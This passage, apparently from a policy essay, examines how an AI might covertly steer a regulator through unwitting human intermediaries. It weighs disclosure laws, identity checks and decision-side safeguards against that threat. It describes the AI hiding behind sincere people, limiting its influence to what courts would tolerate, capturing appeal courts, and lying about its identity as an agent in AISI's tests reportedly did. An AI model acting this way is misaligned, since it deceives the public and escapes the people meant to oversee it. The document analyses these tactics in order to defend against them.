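People can also refute a false claim without knowing who started it. Ecuador's education ministry denied the story about schoolchildren swearing loyalty to Erik Prince months before anyone linked it to Dark Clark. Similarly, the programmer who rejected the AI agent's malicious code in AISI's tests did not need to know what had sent it.

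Courts can overturn a bad decision in the same way. In 1981 the US road safety agency dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had not given adequate reasons for the change. The judges examined the agency's explanation, including its failure to consider requiring airbags alone, and did not have to ask who had persuaded it. The government issued a new rule the following year. If the regulator in the data-centre story dropped her rule because of a poor argument, a court could restore it on similar grounds without learning about the consultant. Voters can also remove an official whose decisions they dislike, even if they don't know who influenced her.

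This kind of reversal depends on somebody noticing that the decision was bad. A court reviewing an agency's reasons will generally accept a debatable decision, so an AI that knew roughly what a court would tolerate could limit its influence to decisions of that kind. If the AI's campaign determined which of several defensible outcomes the regulator chose, the public might have been happy with any of them and would have no reason to re-examine the decision.

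It can also come too late. Nearly two years passed between the agency's decision on airbags and the Supreme Court's ruling, which would be long enough to finish a data centre. Elections have a similar problem on a shorter timescale. Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University points out in CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* that falsehoods spread just before voting leave little time for correction, especially when they concern how to vote.

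Refuting a claim also does not stop whoever made it from making another. Attribution can help with this, because a company that knows which accounts or which AI system is responsible can shut them down. Without attribution, the regulator might restore one rule and then face a new, equally sincere civic group arguing against the next.

The hardest case is when the principal gains control of the body that would review its other gains. Suppose the AI's campaign concerned appointments to the court that hears appeals against the regulator. Each appointment might look reasonable, and by the time anybody objected, the judges deciding the objection would owe their seats to the campaign. In 2004, allies of Venezuela's president, Hugo Chávez, passed a law that enlarged the country's supreme court from 20 judges to 32, and filled the new seats with his supporters. Critics knew who was behind this but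 still had no other court to appeal to.

Attribution would therefore be of little use after such a change, whether or not the principal was hidden. It matters most beforehand, when opponents still control the institutions they would need. An AI would gain far more from hiding behind sincere people while a legislature debated the size of a court than from hiding behind them afterwards. This fits Kokotajlo's argument that the date to watch is the point of no return, and it narrows premise 4 considerably. Unattributed influence does not generally last, but it can if the AI gains control over review before anyone notices.

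### Doubts about whether campaigns change opinion

Exposure can undo a campaign's influence only if the campaign had some effect. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) acknowledges that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but writes that questions remain about whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

Direct measurements have mostly found no effect. Christopher Bail and colleagues (2020) followed 1,239 American Twitter users for a month in late 2017 and found no evidence that interacting with accounts run by the Internet Research Agency substantially changed their political attitudes or behaviour. In their book on four international crises, including the 2019 tensions between India and Pakistan over Kashmir, Freedman and Williams conclude that states find digital campaigns difficult to control, and that such campaigns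 are less likely to influence foreign audiences than domestic ones. Recruiting local people is partly a way round this weaker influence abroad, because a foreign principal's message then comes from a domestic speaker.

The American midterms of November 2026 passed without the disruption many had feared. According to CNA, three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. Political advertisers, mostly Republicans, spent over $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, and the Democrats won easily. The result shows little about the advertisements' effect, since they might have narrowed or widened the Republicans' defeat. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warned that some foreign operations may not have become public, partly because the people they targeted have reasons to keep quiet.

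Other researchers think studies of opinion have looked for the wrong effect. Warren, Linvill and Saucier (2026), in *State-sponsored agenda setting*, examined Storm-1516, a Russian-aligned campaign that pays influencers to spread invented stories. For 11 stories claiming that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had bought luxuries such as yachts and a vineyard, they compared posts on X in the weeks before and after each story appeared. Almost nobody had mentioned these subjects beforehand. In the first week after a story appeared, they came up in an average of 7.5 per cent of all posts about the couple, and in the second week in about 1 per cent. The share of posts linking Zelenskyy with corruption of any kind rose from 10 to about 17 per cent in the first week.

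These figures measure attention, and the 7.5 per cent includes posts that mocked or debunked the stories. The corruption figure leaves out fact-checks, but it relies on a language model whose labels matched those of human coders on only 73 per cent of a test sample. Even allowing for this, the jump is large and came in the week each story was published, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Warren and colleagues give two reasons why such a campaign could matter even when surveys find no change in opinion. First, most people who hear a laundered story hear it from someone retelling it in their own words, so a study that compares readers of the original posts with everyone else will miss much of the effect. Second, politicians pay attention to what their supporters seem to care about. If a legislator sees her supporters discussing Zelenskyy's yachts, she may decide that they have turned against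 aid to Ukraine and vote accordingly, although hardly any of them have changed their minds.

The data cover posts and internet searches, so they do not show that any legislator did this. If one did, exposing the campaign could correct her mistake, but so could an ordinary opinion poll, which would show her what her supporters really thought. The pollster would not need to know that Storm-1516 existed.

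## Rules and checks that could make the source visible

An opinion poll can correct a legislator's mistake even if nobody finds out who caused it. Most of the rules governments have written or considered try to expose the source instead. They apply to the message, the messenger, or the transaction in which a principal hires and pays someone. Other safeguards apply to the decision and, like the poll, work no matter who is behind the influence.

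| Link | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Labels on AI-generated text about public matters | EU law since 2 August 2026; researchers have tested similar labels |
| Messenger | Foreign-agent registration | US law since 1938; changes proposed |
| Messenger | Disclosure of paid endorsements | US law for advertising |
| Messenger | Tracing donations to their original source | Law in Arizona for election advertising |
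| Transaction | AI agents disclose what they are and whom they act for | EU law since 2 August 2026 |
| Transaction | Identity checks on people who rent computers for AI | US proposal from 2024, for foreign customers |
| Transaction | Checks on clients of sites where agents hire people | Proposal |
| Transaction | Personhood credentials | Proposal; similar products in use |
| Decision | Declarations of interest | Binding in some courts and legislatures; tested in the laboratory |
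| Decision | Independent review of evidence | Common practice; tested on journal reviewers |
| Decision | Waiting periods | Law for some decisions |

### Labels on the message

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act covers deepfakes and some AI-generated text. Anyone who uses AI professionally to write or alter text "published with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest" must disclose that AI was used. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to compliance, reprints the paragraph and its exemption. Text needs no label if it "has undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation "holds editorial responsibility" for publishing it.

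The exemption suits a newspaper that uses AI to translate or summarise its own reporting. An editor has checked the result and readers know whom to hold responsible for mistakes, so a label would add little. The European Commission (2026) interprets the exemption strictly in its guidelines. The reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, because a spelling check is not enough. If an AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the publisher must label the text. The publisher should also make it easy to find out who is responsible and how to contact them.

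However, the code does not require signatories to document each review, so an investigator might find an editor's name and a written policy but no record that anyone read a particular article.

Even a careful review can leave the principal hidden, because the editor is responsible for an article's content and may not know who wanted it published. If Middle East Monitor's editors had checked every fact in the articles they accepted from journalists Iran had invented, the exemption would probably have applied.

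Nothing in the data-centre story has to be labelled. The consultant's briefing is private correspondence, and the Commission gives a consultant's AI-altered advice to a client as an example of text outside the rule. The director wrote her own speech. The duty to label also does not apply to platforms that only pass a text on, clients who let an agency decide whether to use AI, or people who post AI-written text in a purely personal capacity.

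Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A separate paragraph of the article requires providers of AI systems to put machine-readable marks in their output. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks do not depend on the user's honesty, but a speech that a director writes herself will not contain them, even if AI output influenced it.

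The Commission published the code in June 2026 and judged it adequate in July. Signing it does not prove compliance, as Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-generated Content* points out. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed at least one of its two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the section for providers, but DeepSeek and Alibaba, two Chinese developers of freely available models, were not on the list. Both must still obey the law if they offer their systems in the EU. A more basic weakness, according to the law firm Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), is that the people most responsible for impersonation and fraud are the least likely to label anything.

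### What a messenger has to know

The US Foreign Agents Registration Act, which prosecutors invoked in the Tenet case, requires agents to name their foreign principal, report what it pays them and label the material they distribute. It also covers work for a company that a foreign principal directs or mostly finances. But agents can register truthfully only if they know that they are acting for someone and that a foreign principal is behind that client.

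Tenet's founders allegedly knew both. Peace Data's freelancers knew only that a website was paying them, and the director in the data-centre story does not know that anybody is using her. She would have no name to put on the form, so prosecutors would learn nothing from her. They also could not convict her for failing to register, because the crime requires a wilful violation.

The act would also miss many AI principals. It defines a foreign principal as a foreign government or political party, or a person or organisation based abroad. An AI is none of these, and an American company might own the servers it runs on. If the AI had set up a foreign shell company, the consultant might have to register, but he would name the shell company and believe he had told the whole truth.

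In February 2025 the Attorney General limited criminal charges under the act to cases of traditional espionage, according to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*. In August 2026 the Justice Department announced it was considering a final version of rule changes it had proposed in January 2025. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the new rule should clarify how to label digital media but also widen exemptions that corporations and law firms often use. The department gave no date for its decision, according to FARA.us' *Final Rules Finally*.

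Paid-endorsement rules require less knowledge. The US Federal Trade Commission expects influencers who recommend a product to disclose payments from the seller and other connections that would affect how people judge the recommendation. They can do this without knowing who owns the seller. But these rules cover advertising rather than political opinion, and the civic group's director received no payment to disclose.

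An Arizona law that voters approved in 2022 requires groups that spend heavily on election advertising to name the original source of large donations. Donors who pass on other people's money must reveal where they got it. If everyone told the truth, the law would expose a simple series of front organisations. But it counts business income as an original source, so disclosure could stop at a profitable company without revealing that an AI ran it.

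The main objection to all such rules is that people sometimes have good reasons to speak anonymously. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, and officials fined her $100 because some of the leaflets did not carry her name. The US Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 1995, holding that anonymous pamphleteering is an honourable tradition that protects unpopular speakers from retaliation. The court had already stopped Alabama in 1958 from obtaining the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation whose members faced violence and being fired from their jobs. A rule that required every civic group to reveal its supporters could expose many vulnerable people to catch a few front groups.

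Governments can also use registration against their critics. In 2024 Georgia passed a law requiring media and voluntary organisations that received over 20 per cent of their funding from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". The next year it adopted a near copy of the American act. The paperwork can be a serious burden for a small group, and the official label may drive away supporters even if the group has never taken instructions from anyone. Disclosure rules are easier to defend when they apply only to large payments or paid political work, but a principal can then avoid them by staying below the threshold or persuading someone to help for free.

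### Checks on customers and agents

Intermediaries cannot disclose a source they don't know, but the companies that an AI needs for its campaign could collect information about their customers before the campaign starts. Banks have long done this under anti-money-laundering rules. When an American bank opens an account for a company, it generally has to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company and one person with significant control over it.

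Such a check would probably give investigators a person to question about the AI's trade association. That person might be an employee who thought the association was genuine, or just a figurehead. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, describes a 1986 thought experiment that tests the limits of this approach. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a company that replaced its workers with machines, handed its decisions to computers and bought back its own shares until it had no owner. He argued that corporate law did not prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice. A bank might notice if it required the company to have a controlling person, but the company could hire someone for that role.

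In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar checks for companies that rent out computing power. These companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models. No provider's logs exist for a self-hosted model, but these checks could help investigators trace one that ran on rented American machines. The rule would not cover American customers or people who run a freely available model on their own hardware.

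The EU has gone further by regulating what an agent tells the people it contacts. Under Article 50(1), companies that provide AI agents must design them to disclose that they are AIs. The European Commission says in its guidelines that an agent must also disclose the person it is acting for. If the agent in the data-centre story followed these rules, its first email would tell the consultant that an AI wrote it. He could then refuse the job, ask more questions or later testify about it.

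Article 50 is the only existing rule discussed here under which an AI's first human contact would be told directly that they are dealing with an AI, but it depends on the agent's honesty. An operator who hosts their own model might remove the instruction to disclose. The EU does not exempt open-source systems from Article 50, but the rule would be hard to enforce against an anonymous operator. An AI that had chosen its own aim might have no person to name and would have reason to lie, as the agent in AISI's tests did when it wrote under invented names.

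Article 50(1) also does not require the consultant to warn the director, because it covers direct contact with an AI and excludes output passed on by another person. The Article 50(4) label does not apply to the consultant's private briefing either, so he could be the only one told that an AI was involved.

Technical identifiers could make an agent's claims about itself easier to check. In 2024 Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running AI system an identifier, linked to information such as who had deployed it and any past incidents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already uses a limited version, adding a cryptographic signature to its requests to websites so a site can confirm which service sent them. An investigator would still have to ask OpenAI which customer was using the agent, and a self-hosted agent could leave out the signature or have a person make contact for it.

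Marketplaces where agents hire people could also run checks. The JURIST commentary explains that on RentAHuman, it is unclear whether a worker's contract is with the agent's developer, the account holder or the platform. Each worker may see only a small part of a larger project, but the platform can see every task an account posts, and payments go through ordinary card and bank transfers. The platform could therefore verify who funds an account, show workers that name and keep the account's tasks in one record.

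The EU already requires larger online marketplaces to collect identity and payment details from businesses that sell to consumers. A similar rule could cover clients who hire workers, though clients could avoid it by recruiting through private messages.

Identity checks can exclude honest people. When the Iranian lawyer signed up to RentAHuman as a worker, the site told him that its advertised jobs were not available in his country. It cited no specific law, and he argues that compliance software often blocks more people than sanctions require. Strict checks on clients could also shut out dissidents, refugees and small groups that lack formal paperwork, while a well-funded front could hire an accountant to prepare it.

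Rules could also require model providers to keep records. The EU's code lists "fingerprinting or logging" as an optional measure for tracing text to the system that produced it. Such a record might help if an AI had drafted the director's speech, but logs of instructions and actions would be more useful for finding out who chose its aim. Keeping those logs for every user would create a large store of private conversations, which hackers could steal or governments could demand. Deleting the logs sooner would reduce this risk, but they might be gone before anyone became suspicious of the regulator's decision.

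### What a personhood credential proves

In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are real people without revealing who they are. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would check each applicant and give them only one credential. The holder could then use cryptography to show a website that the credential was valid, and different websites could not link the same person's accounts.

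Anonymous credentials that prove their holder is human would make fake-account campaigns more expensive. If a social network allowed one account per credential, an operator who wanted 1,000 accounts would need the credentials of 1,000 people. The anonymity would also partly answer the free speech objection, because a dissident could prove she was human without giving her name to the network or the government it answered to.

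But the credential proves only that a real person obtained it. That person may have sold it, lent it or let software use it. The company World scans people's irises to establish that they are unique humans. In 2023 reporters found people in China buying World credentials from people in other countries. Better technology might require the holder to be physically present each time the credential is used, but the holder could still be reading out somebody else's instructions.

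The director would pass every such test because she is human, believes she is speaking for herself, and needs only her own credential. If these credentials made fake accounts much harder to run, recruiting people like her would become more attractive. Websites might also present verified users as more trustworthy, which would make her more credible even though nobody had checked who briefed her.

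### Safeguards at the decision

A regulator can ask who helped to prepare a submission and who paid for that help without suspecting that an AI is involved. When an outside group submits a brief to the US Supreme Court, it must generally disclose whether a party's lawyer helped to write it and name any outsiders who paid for its preparation. If the regulator in the data-centre story asked the director who had helped her prepare, she could truthfully name the consultant even though she knew nothing about his client. The regulator could then ask him who had paid for the briefing. If the regulator asked only about payments to the director, it would not learn about the consultant.

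People may not fully allow for a conflict of interest even when it is disclosed. In a 2005 study by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they disclosed this, they exaggerated even more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A declaration is therefore more useful if it leads the regulator to check the evidence.

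An independent reviewer could recalculate the rule's cost to local businesses and look for facts that the director left out. This would work whether the misleading argument came from an AI, a company or a sincere campaigner. But reviewers miss a lot. In a 1998 experiment, Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers, who commented on only two of them on average.

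Reviewers who know that someone may have selected the evidence can look for omissions, though they will rarely find them all. They should avoid relying on the AI system that prepared the case, because it could leave out the same facts again. A small agency could not afford a full review of every submission, so it would have to save full reviews for decisions that are hard to undo.

Waiting periods give reviewers time to work and let the effects of persuasion fade. In Sweden, parliament normally has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. A campaign that won the first vote would have to keep its support through the election to win the second. Such a rule would be especially valuable for changes to courts and other bodies that review later decisions.

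The delay has to apply to the step that people cannot reverse. In the data-centre story, the AI may need the rule out of force for only six months, so a long wait before the regulator could restore it would help the AI. It would be better to delay the start of construction until the appeal period had ended. Delay also does harm in an emergency and can benefit anyone who prefers the status quo, including an AI trying to block a new safety rule.

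These safeguards do not require anyone to accuse the director of working for an AI, an accusation that dishonest people can use to their advantage. In experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, published in 2024, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could gain support by dismissing true reports of their own scandals as misinformation. The tactic worked against written reports but generally not against video.

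A politician could make much the same use of the claim that an AI was secretly behind a protest movement, though the researchers did not test this. The claim would be harder to disprove than a claim that a report was false, because sincere protesters could not show that nobody had manipulated them. Where AI-run campaigns are rare, most such accusations would also be wrong. A regulator can protect herself against a hidden AI without making that accusation if she checks every group's figures and asks every speaker to say who helped them.
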